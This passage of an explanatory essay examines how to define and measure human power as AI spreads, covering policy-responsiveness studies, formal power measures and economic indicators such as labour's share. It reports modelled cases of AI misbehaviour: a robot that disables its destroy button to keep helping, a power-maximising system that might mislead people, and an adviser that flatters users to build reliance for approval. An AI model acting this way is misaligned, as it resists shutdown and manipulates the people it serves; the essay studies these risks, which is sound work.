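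An economy, a government or a chatbot described as aligned with human preferences might not satisfy people if they wanted something else, and people might be unable to correct it if it stopped satisfying them. The argument for gradual disempowerment is mainly about people's ability to steer and correct societal systems, which they can lose even as they become more satisfied.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, expects this to happen in politics. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that politicians will gradually become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT. He said that politicians who use AI will be more effective and that voters will feel better represented, at least in the short run.

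### Whose wishes does American policy follow?

Political scientists have had the same difficulty in a long dispute about the United States. Martin Gilens collected opinion polls on 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. For each proposal, he estimated support at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles and checked whether it became law within four years.

Proposals with more support were more likely to pass, whichever income group Gilens looked at. But the groups wanted much the same things. The correlation between the middle group's preferences and the richest group's was 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly. Gilens could not tell whether politicians were following one group or both, so he looked separately at proposals on which support in two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. When he compared the richest and poorest groups this way,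 he estimated the strength of policy's response at 0.46 for the richest and almost zero (0.02) for the poorest. Gilens and Page later analysed all the proposals together, along with the positions of interest groups, and concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same data to measure how often the groups disagree. Majorities of the middle and richest groups took the same side on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or 89.6%. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rich did not always want conservative policies. One of their wins widened access to the abortion pill RU-486, which a majority of the middle group opposed.

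But counting wins measures success, and some of the middle group's success was luck. Most proposals in American politics fail, and the middle opposed 107 of the 185 while the rich opposed only 78. If all 185 had been equally likely to pass, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87, the reverse of what happened. Branham and colleagues partly allow for this by comparing pass rates, which were 37% for proposals that only the rich favoured and 26% for those that only the middle favoured. The rich therefore seem to have had an advantage, though one far short of the complete dominance that Gilens and Page described.

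### Representation by coincidence

In 2015, the political scientist Peter Enns argued that people with middle incomes do not revolt against their supposed lack of influence because policy usually matches their preferences anyway. He called this coincidental representation. It can occur even when groups differ in how much they support each proposal, as long as they rank the proposals in a similar order. Suppose support for both new schools and new roads is 12 points higher among the rich than among people with middle incomes, but both groups prefer schools. Politicians who follow either group will start with schools.

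Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that a group's influence over policy differs from the match between policy and its preferences. He and Page had already written that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but as "coincident beneficiaries" who did not cause them, which makes them lucky in Barry's terms. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that if policy had matched the middle group's wishes as often as it matched those of the affluent on the proposals Gilens emphasised, only about 20 outcomes, or 1.1% of all the proposals, would have been different.

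Both can be right. A change in 20 outcomes is a small loss of success, but it is a poor measure of influence, because the number depends on how often the groups happened to disagree in those years. The unresponsive AI system would also look nearly harmless in a year when the councillors had not changed their minds.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, then raised a more serious problem, which is that studying only the proposals on which groups differ can create a false impression of influence. A simplified example shows how:

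| Proposals | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich keener | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Rich keener | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Poor keener | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Poor keener | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Among the proposals that the rich like more, those with 20 points more support from the poor have a 10-point higher chance of passing, and the same is true among the proposals that the poor like more. But if we ignore the support of the rich and assume equal numbers of both kinds of proposal, 40% pass at every level of support among the poor, so the poor seem to have no influence. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears when we combine the parts.

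We can't tell from these numbers whether politicians respond to the poor. The numbers fit a government that considers only the rich, since proposals pass 30% of the time when 30% of the rich support them, 40% when 50% do, and 50% when 70% do. They fit equally well if the government gives both groups the same weight but, for some other reason, is 10 points more likely to pass whatever the rich like more than the poor do.

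Enns found the same ambiguity in the real data. He created 1,000 artificial data sets in which the richest and poorest groups had equal influence, but Gilens's method estimated the poorest group's influence at about zero and the richest group's at 0.49. After Enns corrected for the paradox, the method produced nearly equal estimates for the two groups, 0.31 and 0.32, even when he had built the data so that only the richest had influence. He concludes that Gilens's data cannot show whether policy responds to any particular income group.

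Enns could say more about the public as a whole and organised business, because their wishes are almost unrelated (correlation −0.07). Policy followed both, with no statistically significant difference between the two estimates.

In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), Gelman asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion, since proposals still pass more often when the affluent are the more supportive group. Enns doubts that this pattern is an advantage to the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a cut of $700 million to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. A better chance of passing such a cut would hardly benefit the affluent, since most of them opposed it. Enns thinks that billionaires or large corporations may be responsible for the pattern. If so, the affluent are lucky when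 they share the wishes of these more powerful actors and unlucky when they don't. Gilens's data can't test this because the affluent in it are people at the 90th income percentile, where a family earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly as much as two Californian schoolteachers.

### Looking for influence where wishes change

When five councillors always agree, none of them is ever decisive, so agreement hides influence in small groups too. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) generalises this point. A simple formula links each member's success to her chance of being decisive, but only if members vote independently, as if tossing coins. When votes are correlated in the way the Shapley–Shubik measure assumes, members of an equal-vote committee succeed more often and are decisive less often than when they vote independently.

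Influence can therefore be observed only where wishes conflict or vary. As the American dispute shows, researchers who pick out the conflicts afterwards may pick a misleading set. They do better if they can vary the wishes themselves, which is impossible with a nation's opinions but fairly easy with a city's AI system. Suppose the councillors choose 200 minor items they don't care about and toss a coin for each to decide which option to request. The obedient system would provide the requested option about 160 times, and the unresponsive system about 100 times, by chance.

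The benevolent system is harder to test because it may detect that the councillors don't mean what they ask for. The city would have to wait until they really changed their minds, then check whether the system did what they now wanted. Even then, the city wouldn't learn what the system would do if it stopped being benevolent.

### Could a peaceful loss of power be acceptable?

Some would say that a loss of power is not worth worrying about if people remain satisfied. Groups have often lost relative power as economies grew, as the aristocracy did during the Industrial Revolution. Few people today regret its decline. Individual aristocrats could still live well, and almost everyone else became better off. On this view, humans could also prosper in an economy run mostly by AI systems, protected by law and trading what they own. They would lose relative power without the hardship that makes absolute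 disempowerment frightening. The AI systems might also have interests that deserve some weight.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. We approve of the aristocracy's decline largely because other people gained the power it lost. If humanity as a whole lost power to AI, no humans would gain it, so we could approve of that loss only because it served the interests of AI systems or brought greater prosperity. The aristocrats also became ordinary citizens of countries that still needed people to work and fight.

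Duvenaud uses the aristocracy to argue the opposite. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see the new industries growing, yet they mostly failed to share in the new wealth. As far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Kings, who had owned everything, became figureheads. He therefore doubts that legal ownership alone would let humans keep control of a machine economy.

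He still expects people to live in comfort for a long period while the machine economy grows. The danger comes when land, energy or some other basic resource becomes scarce. A family might be living happily on one acre that could support millions of digital minds. The government or the rest of the economy might consider those minds more deserving and come to see the family's use of the land as a selfish waste, so the family's comfort would depend on others continuing to tolerate it.

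Duvenaud admits he has no decisive argument that this would happen, because keeping humans alive might be very cheap. In a machine economy 1,000 times as large as today's, everything the world now produces would equal 0.1% of output. But someone would have to keep choosing to spend that much on people, and land and energy prices could rise much faster than other prices. Such choices have turned out very differently for royal families. Britain's kept its palaces after losing nearly all its power, while revolutionaries in Russia shot the last tsar and his family the year after he abdicated.

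Duvenaud responds to people who would welcome a future run by AI systems by arguing that humans should keep control and then decide whether they want that future. If they do, they can still create it. Wiblin points out that this may not persuade someone who believes that some things are good whether or not anyone endorses them. On that view, a future could be good even if humans never chose it.

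## Can human power be given a mathematical definition?

The scores for the city's three AI systems depended on knowing which of two options the councillors wanted. Several AI researchers have tried to define power more generally, to cover anything a person might want and plans with many steps. Most of them use a framework called a Markov decision process. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as the city's accounts and the latest draft budget. An action is something a person can do in that state, such as asking for an amendment, and it leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

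The definitions below measure what one person could bring about from a given state of the world, whereas voting-power measures and RAND's coalition metrics start from the rules of a collective decision.

### Counting the outcomes

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure they called empowerment. It treats the world as a communication channel, through which a person's actions send information to the future:

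empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

*I*(*A*; *S*) is the number of bits that the person's actions *A* carry about the later state *S*. "Max" means we use the mix of actions that makes this number highest.

If chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes an agent's actions can produce, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes. Suppose a councillor can send the drafting system any of eight instructions, each producing a different budget. Her empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If an update makes five of the instructions produce the same budget, only four different budgets remain possible and her empowerment falls to 2 bits. Unreliability also lowers empowerment. With two instructions, she has 1 bit if the system always obeys, but only 0.53 bits if it does the opposite 10% of the time.

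She has this empowerment even if she never sends an instruction. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, explains that empowerment covers only potential influence, so it avoids Morriss's exercise fallacy.

But the formula does not take goals into account, so it counts outcomes that nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three moves, and an assistant chooses between two set-ups. In the first, the person can flip any one of seven switches at each move, or do nothing, but cannot reach any of the goals. This allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. In the second, the switches do not work, but the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three moves,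 or reach none. This allows 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the first set-up. In the city, the equivalent would be a system that let councillors choose all the fonts and colours in the budget document but gave them no say over the spending.

### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put goals into the definition. They wanted to know whether AI agents would tend to seek power, but their measure, which they write in capitals as POWER, applies to people too:

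POWER(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

For a given goal, *R*(*s*) is how good the present state *s* is, and *V*(*s*) is the total value of the best possible plan that starts there. The discount factor *γ* sets how much the future counts. If it is 0.95, a benefit one step away is worth 95% as much as the same benefit now. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because nobody controls the state they are already in, and the fraction at the front converts the total to the scale of a single step. The formula averages over many goals drawn at random from some distribution.

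Suppose each goal gives every state a random value between 0 and 1. Someone stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random value. Someone who can move to either of two states and stay there has 2/3, the average of the higher of two random values. Similarly, a councillor who could choose among ten budgets would have 10/11, so the first few options add the most.

These results depend on the distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues prove that more options give more POWER under most distributions, in a precise sense of "most", but they note that some distributions give the highest POWER to a dead end. This might not matter much for a claim about what AI agents tend to do, but it matters a lot for judging whether residents have lost power, because whoever weights the goals can determine the answer. If goals about parks count a hundred times as much as goals about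 housing, residents who can change only the parks will look powerful.

POWER also mixes ability with luck. If we think a certain dead end would be worth 0.9 under nearly every goal, a person trapped there scores 0.9, higher than the 2/3 scored by someone with a real choice.

### Counting the goals people can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count roughly how many goals a person could reliably attain. For each goal *g*, they estimate the probability *p*(*g*) that the person would reach it if they tried. They then square these probabilities, add them up and take the logarithm:

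*W* = log₂ Σ *p*(*g*)²

A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Suppose a second person can choose between two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two further outcomes. This person can pursue four goals, each with a 1/2 probability of success, so the sum of the squared probabilities is 4 × 1/4 = 1, which gives 0 bits. Without the squaring, both people would have 1 bit. Any exponent above 1 gives reliable choices a higher score in this way, and the paper describes 2 as a natural choice.

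The probabilities can allow for human error, so having more options can reduce a person's power. In one model, the best number of options is about 19 for a person who chooses fairly accurately and about 6 for someone who makes more mistakes. Empowerment, by contrast, would keep rising as options were added.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026) shows that a short list of axioms leads to a formula of this form. One axiom requires that adding an unreachable goal leaves a person's power unchanged, and another that a person's power across two unconnected situations is the sum of their power in each. The most debatable axiom is neutrality, which makes power depend only on how likely a person is to attain their goals, regardless of what those goals are. Being able to feed one's children then counts as much as being able to choose a font, if both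 are equally likely to succeed. Lukes's example of the judge who can impose the death penalty is an argument against this axiom.

Neutrality also makes the result depend on which goals are listed. A councillor who can keep the library shut or open it on any one day of the week has 1 bit of power if the list contains only "open" and "shut", and 3 bits if it includes each day separately. Heitzig and Potham's measure drops the explicit weights used in POWER, but choosing the list has much the same effect as choosing weights.

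### The remote control with no labels

David Krueger, a co-author of the original paper on gradual disempowerment, objects in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that a remote control able to change anything in the universe would not empower people much if the AI that gave it to them never explained the buttons.

Suppose the remote has eight buttons, each with a different, certain effect. Its owner has 3 bits of empowerment with or without labels. POWER is also the same either way, because it assumes the best possible plan, which an owner who doesn't know the buttons cannot carry out. Heitzig and Potham's measure is better here because it distinguishes the two cases. With labels, the owner can attain any of eight goals with certainty and has 3 bits. Without them, the owner has a one in eight chance of pressing the right button for each goal, so the sum is 8 × 1/64 = 1/8 and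 the score is −3 bits.

An AI system that maximised this measure would also have a reason to make clear what each of its buttons does. The 2025 version assumes that people plan for the worst thing the system has not ruled out, so they can achieve more when it commits in advance to what each button will do.

A control with wrong labels is worse than one with no labels. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a control with two goals that works 90% of the time, and then swap its buttons. An observer who sees only the outcomes can still learn 0.9 bits about what the person was trying to do, but the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero, so a measure that counts only information cannot detect the swap. People would notice after a while and press the other button. That is good enough for a television, but if the control operated the whole universe, the first wrong press might be irreversible.

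### Harm to bystanders

A measure of one person's power leaves out everyone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how this omission can affect others. They built small grid worlds where a user and a bystander each try to reach squares that keep changing, while an AI assistant moves boxes to help the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's actions had less influence on later states than they would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

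They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. Assistants trained to maximise the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that tried to infer the user's goal did so in 49% to 96%. The 96% figure came from assistants that could also freeze the bystander for three steps. The researchers suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way.

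Some of these cases are failures to help rather than interference. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moves the box because doing so would not help the user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it by accident, so the bystander counts as disempowered even though their situation got no worse. The measure also uses the bystander's actual behaviour, not the mix of actions that would give the bystander the most influence, so someone who always does the same thing has no influence to lose. This is the exercise fallacy again. Still, an assistant that stays on the bystander's goal has clearly reduced what the bystander can do.

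Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

Heitzig and Potham also count everyone, but give the most weight to the people with the least power. Under their preferred setting, if two people each have 1 bit of power, no gain in one person's power would make up for taking away the other's only choice. This would protect bystanders better than a simple sum. But the AI would have to know everyone its actions affect, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh one person's power against another's.

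### If AI maximised human power

Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to use their measure as an objective, and some of the results are appealing. In a simple test, a robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and stepped aside so that a person could get through. It did this in all five training runs, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. The 2026 paper also models a person who gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and in that model the robot asks for one confirmation before it obeys.

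A less welcome result comes from the paper's model of a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. The robot usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people who rely on its help would lose that help for good. The formula treats pressing the destroy button as one more thing a person might want to do, whereas a theorist of domination such as Pettit would see the button as the external check that makes the robot's help safe to accept. The robot undervalues this check because it calculates people's power on the assumption that it will keep following its own helpful policy. The paper suggests making the system assume a small chance that it will start to act at random or even against human power, which should give it a reason to make people less dependent on it.

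Heitzig and Potham also expect, without a formal analysis, that such a system might mislead people about how others will behave if the truth would make them cooperate less. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it understands. They think it is unclear whether these effects are bad, since the system would cause them only when they increase total human power. But that total is only what the formula measures, and a powerful system would be very good at finding whatever the formula leaves out. Krueger warns that a notion of power may be useful for measurement but a poor target for an AI system.

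### Power as what a person can guarantee

Adam Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, also from August 2026, studies how much power a person could lose to an AI adviser that can only talk. Such an adviser is supposed to be safe because people can ignore it.

The paper sets four conditions for a measure of power in this setting. First, it must not depend on a distribution of goals, since the person already has particular aims. Second, it must measure steering rather than luck. Third, it must be zero if the adviser's messages have no effect, and if the person obeys every message, it must equal the power of an AI that acts directly. Fourth, it must be possible to subtract one amount of power from another, so that a loss can be expressed as a number. POWER fails the first two conditions. Empowerment fails the last, because a loss of two bits does not show what people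 can still achieve by their own standards.

Oberman starts with an ordering that needs no weights. One position gives at least as much power as another if every future a person could bring about from the second is also available from the first. A councillor who can choose to fund libraries, roads or parks has more power than one who can choose only libraries or roads. The ordering leaves many pairs unranked, such as a rich person who is housebound and a poor one who can travel. But any measure that never falls when options are added will agree with the ordering on the pairs it ranks. Heitzig and Potham's measure can contradict the ordering when people make mistakes, because extra options can then reduce their measured power.

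With an adviser involved, the futures a person can bring about depend on what the adviser says. Oberman therefore defines human power as the value a person can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

*W*(*x*, *ε*) = max over the person's plans of [min over the adviser's messages of *V*]

Here *x* is the state, *V* is the value of the outcome by the person's own standards, and *ε* is reliance, the share of the time the person does what the adviser says instead of following their own plan. We take the plan that does best against the worst possible messages. This makes Pettit's idea of domination precise, because the value the plan guarantees depends on what the adviser could do, not on what it actually does.

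Reliance differs from Dahl's measure *M*. The adviser that raised a councillor's support for its proposals from 50% to 90% had an *M* of 0.4. In Oberman's model, the councillor's reliance is 0.8, because she follows the adviser 80% of the time and her own judgment the other 20%, when she agrees with half the proposals (80% + 10% = 90%). *M* is half her reliance because she would have agreed with the adviser half the time anyway.

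Reliance also changes over time:

next *ε* = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

*η* is how much a message builds reliance, for instance by flattering the person, and *δ* is how fast reliance fades. With *η* = 0.1 and no fading, reliance goes from 0 to 0.10 to 0.19, and each step is smaller because less independence remains. Oberman proves that the guarantee never rises as reliance grows, as long as the adviser can also recommend what the person already planned to do. Without that condition, a more obedient user could be harder to help if the adviser's only message was bad advice.

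### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

Whether an adviser gains by building reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Left alone, they always do the hard task. The adviser steers them towards the easy one and is rewarded with their approval. In each round it can either just answer or cultivate reliance, which lowers approval by 0.1 in that round and raises reliance by 1% of the person's remaining independence. People approve more of an adviser they rely on, so each 0.01 increase in reliance adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Reliance does not fade within a session, and the discount factor is 0.95.

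If a session has 15 rounds, cultivating in the first round pays off in the 14 that follow:

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

This is less than the penalty of 0.1, and cultivating later would yield even less, so the best policy never cultivates. A sixteenth round brings the total to about 0.102, which makes cultivating worthwhile.

In that sixteenth round, the amount the person can guarantee, 1 − *ε*, falls only from 1 to 0.99. If the session has no limit and the other assumptions stay the same, the adviser can expect to wait longer for its reward. It would then cultivate for 64 rounds and stop when reliance reached about 0.47, leaving the person able to guarantee only 0.53 per round.

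The exact numbers apply only to the example, since Oberman chose them to make the arithmetic work. The general result assumes that reliance increases approval, that advisers try to get approval, and that reliance returns to zero between sessions. Wiping an AI system's memory after every fifteenth message does not return reliance to zero, because the user keeps the habit of trusting the system.

### Two parts of the loss

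Oberman splits a person's loss into two parts and subtracts a credit:

loss = displacement + lost guarantee − credit for help

Displacement is the damage that would remain even if the person stopped listening to the adviser. The lost guarantee is what they can no longer secure because they follow it so often. The credit reflects how much better the adviser actually behaves than it might.

Suppose the city council could have achieved 100 points by its own standards when it first hired an AI adviser. The adviser has since persuaded it to sell two library buildings, so even a fully independent council could now reach only 80, a displacement of 20. Because the councillors rely on the adviser, they can guarantee only 50, a further loss of 30. The adviser gives fairly good advice and they reach 70, which is 20 above the guaranteed 50 and counts as a credit of 20. The total loss is 20 + 30 − 20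 = 30, the difference between the original 100 and the actual 70.

The total can therefore be zero even when reliance is very high. If an adviser always recommended what the council was about to do, the credit would equal the lost guarantee and cancel it out. Anyone worried about domination should look at the guarantee separately, because the council still could not protect itself if the adviser changed.

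The parts also respond to different safeguards. A firm cap on reliance, which the adviser cannot influence, would limit how much of the guarantee is lost. Short sessions would remove the incentive to build reliance, but neither safeguard would bring back the library buildings. A test at launch that finds low reliance gives no lasting protection, because the adviser's messages later raise it.

### What the model leaves out

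The person's aims never change in this model. If the adviser persuades a councillor to stop caring about libraries, she has lost something by her original standards, but the model cannot represent the change in her aims. Shaping what people want is the third dimension of power, which Oberman leaves to future work.

The model also assumes that skills do not fade. It compares how the council does with how it could have done alone at the start, and assumes it could still do as well alone if it stopped taking advice. If nobody has drafted a budget for ten years, that assumption is false, and neither limits on reliance nor short sessions would help.

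People in the model either obey the adviser or follow a plan they made without it. They never use its information to make a better plan, although most people hope advice will help them do that. They are also as likely to follow terrible advice as good advice. A councillor who accepts most recommendations would probably still reject a proposal to sell the town hall for £1, so the model may understate what she can guarantee.

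Oberman studies one person and one adviser. In a whole society, the officials who would enforce a limit on reliance would use AI advisers too, so the advisers might come to influence the limit.

### What the formulas would need from real people

| Measure | Account of power it makes precise | Data it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | The difference people's actions could make, whatever they want | The results of many actions, including ones people rarely take |
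| POWER | Morriss's ability, averaged over goals | The same, plus a list of goals, a weight for each and the best plan for each |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure | Ability given what people know and how others behave, close to Morriss's ableness | A list of goals and how often people succeed when they pursue each one |
| Oberman's guaranteed value | Pettit's freedom from domination | People's own aims, how well they do without the adviser, and how far they would follow its worst advice |

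Oberman also measures the adviser's power by how far the adviser can move events from what the person would have done, which restates Dahl's definition. The paper matches the shrinking guarantee to Bachrach and Baratz's second dimension of power, but this match is looser, because a councillor with zero reliance can still lose options if a drafting system leaves them off her list.

Ordinary records cannot supply most of these data, because they show only the goals people pursued. Residents who have given up asking for a better flat will not appear in them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a more modest measure that a city could calculate from its logs. Suppose residents ask an AI system for one of four services and get what they wanted 80% of the time, while the outcome of a typical request would match a randomly chosen goal only 25% of the time. By their formula, outcomes then carry at least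 0.96 bits of information about what residents wanted, out of a possible 2. The city would also have to track the success rate, because the formula still gives 0.21 bits if residents get what they want only 5% of the time. It also could not use the score to train the system, because the system would then learn to raise the score.

The city could test whether people can achieve goals nobody is currently pursuing by giving volunteers a copy of the budget system and asking each to get one randomly chosen change into the draft. Suppose that with the old finance office, volunteers succeeded 70% of the time on each of four changes. With the AI system, they always succeed on two and succeed 30% of the time on the others. Average success has fallen from 70% to 65%, so people have lost power if we weight the goals equally, as POWER might. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, their power has risen from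 0.97 to 1.12 bits, because the formula gives extra weight to reliable success. Oberman's ordering does not rank the two systems, because volunteers do better on two changes and worse on two.

The guarantee is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe the worst advice an adviser could give. The city could measure what councillors achieve with the adviser switched off. It could also run a practice budget in which researchers secretly reverse some recommendations, and count how often councillors follow the reversed ones. This would measure how much councillors rely on the adviser, but only for the kinds of bad advice the researchers had thought of.

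## Which indicators would show that human influence is falling?

Researchers can run a practice budget with five councillors but not with a whole country, so to track human influence on that scale they will mostly have to rely on indicators, statistics that stand in for something harder to observe. An indicator has construct validity if it measures what people use it to measure. A city could count its library loans exactly and still misjudge how much its residents read, because the count leaves out the books they buy. Many proposed indicators of disempowerment have this weakness, because they measure something that AI is changing without showing whether anyone has lost power.

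### Four tests

An indicator of lost influence should distinguish losing power from merely using AI. A councillor who has an AI system add up the budget but decides for herself what to cut has not lost power over the budget. Taking an AI system's advice is not enough to show a loss of power either, and *Who's in Charge?* does not treat deference to an AI assistant as disempowerment in itself.

The indicator should also distinguish what people can do from what they actually do. Morriss calls confusing the two the exercise fallacy. For example, a council that has never dismissed its AI adviser may still be able to do so.

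People's influence can fall while their satisfaction rises. This could happen if a city replaced an AI system that follows people's instructions with one that ignores them but guesses well what they want. An indicator that measures only whether people like the results will not detect the loss of influence.

Finally, a fall in an indicator may be temporary. A council may rely heavily on AI in a year when half the finance office leaves, then hire new staff and go back to writing its own drafts. Researchers cannot tell from a falling indicator alone whether a loss is permanent in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense, so they would also have to estimate what it would take to reverse the fall.

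An indicator that fails one of these tests can still be useful if another indicator makes up for it, but it is risky to rely on several indicators that all fail the same test.

### Metrics for the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for each of the three systems they discuss. For the economy, they would track labour's share of GDP and AI's share, counted separately from labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the distribution of wealth between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people.

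AI's share of GDP would be hard to calculate and harder to interpret. Suppose an architect charges £10,000 for a design and spends £200 on AI services that save her three weeks of work. AI's share could be the £200 she paid or the several thousand pounds that the saved time was worth. We couldn't tell from either figure who decided what the building would look like.

Unsupervised spending is a better indicator because it concerns control, but the measurement depends on what counts as supervision. If a company makes an employee approve every purchase, its unsupervised spending falls to zero, even if the employee spends only seven seconds on each.

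The cultural metrics include the proportion of popular content made by people rather than AI, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI are. Neither metric distinguishes using AI from losing power to it. A film might count as AI content even if a director plans every shot and has AI generate the images, while a song counts as human even if a band records it because an algorithm predicted a hit. Kulveit and colleagues also want tests of whether AI models can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or create new ideologies. These tests would give useful warning of what AI systems could do to people, but they would not show that anyone has lost influence yet.

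For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation (as a sign of whether people can understand it), the role of AI in lawmaking, courts and security forces, and how much traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Complexity is a poor guide because tax codes were long and obscure well before AI, and a citizen whose AI adviser accurately explains a 900-page act may be better able to contest it than her parents would have been. A short, simple law could also give an AI system complete control over welfare payments.

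The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is a much more direct indicator of human influence, but the dispute over Gilens's data shows how hard it is to estimate, even with opinion polls on 1,779 proposals.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge many of these difficulties. They note that researchers often lack an external reference point for how well a system serves people, and they leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Until researchers can make that distinction, most of these metrics will mainly measure how much people use AI.

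### The falling labour share

Labour's share of income has a longer official record than any of the newer metrics, and in 2026 it reached new lows in the United States. In the third quarter, wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income an economy generates, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The annual share was on track to fall below half for the first time since records began in 1929.

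Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that labour's share had stayed at around 60% for over a century. Much of the gap between that figure and 49.6% comes from definitions. Employee compensation leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work, whereas the series the paper cites includes an estimate of it. Fortune (2026) reported another figure for compensation, 61.9%, from the KPMG economist Diane Swonk.

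| Measure of labour's share in the United States | Earlier value | Recent value |
|---|---|---|
| Employee compensation as a share of GDI | 51.0% (early 2026) | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Official labour share for businesses outside farming | 66.2% (late 1960) | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Swonk's figure for employee compensation | 66.6% (1982) | 61.9% (reported in February 2026) |

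Changes in labour's share are meaningful only within a single series. Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind* gives the early-2026 GDI figure, which consists of 42.0% for wages and salaries and 9.0% for benefits and payroll contributions. The figure for businesses comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, and the 1960 peak is from a chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. By that measure, labour has lost about a fifth of its share since 1960, which makes it doubtful that the share has been stable for a century, at least in recent decades.

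It is much less clear that AI is responsible. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dates the start of the fall to 2001, long before today's AI systems existed. In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2021) reviewed the proposed causes, which include new technology, trade with China, the market power of large firms, weaker unions and a changing workforce. They concluded that the studies together explain the decline "many times over", meaning that the estimated effects of the different causes add up to far more than the actual fall. Anyone who now attributes the fall to AI could easily overstate its effect in the same way.

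Economists disagree about why the labour share has fallen since the pandemic. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, compared this fall with earlier ones. It found that the labour share moved with the business cycle much as before, and that shifts of activity within the economy contributed about as much as in earlier falls. S&P Global (2026) instead named technological change, particularly AI, as a leading contributor.

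AI can also lower labour's share without replacing anyone. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that data centres are absorbing money that would otherwise have gone into houses and factories. Data centres employ very few people for the capital they use, so total demand for labour falls. If this is the main reason labour's share is falling, workers have lost some bargaining power but might regain it when the building boom ends. The argument for gradual disempowerment is about a loss that would continue because employers no longer needed people.

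A model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) illustrates how hard it would be to tell a temporary fall in labour's share of income from a lasting one. The share dips while AI spreads, then settles at about 40% if automation creates no new kinds of work for people, or about 60% if new tasks fully offset the automated ones. An observer during the dip would need to know how quickly new work was appearing, which labour's share does not measure.

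The labour share is better at separating influence from satisfaction. In the main version of the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises real wages but lowers labour's share of income, because output grows faster than pay. A 10% increase in AI capital reduces labour's share by about 1%. A survey of living standards would show only the improvement. Something similar may already be happening. Daily Tidings reports that American wages and salaries rose about 4% over a year, before adjusting for inflation, while their share of income fell.

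The labour share is worst at measuring capacity. Employees who become replaceable lose leverage even if their pay stays the same, so their loss of power may not reduce labour's share until years later.

### Looking behind adoption

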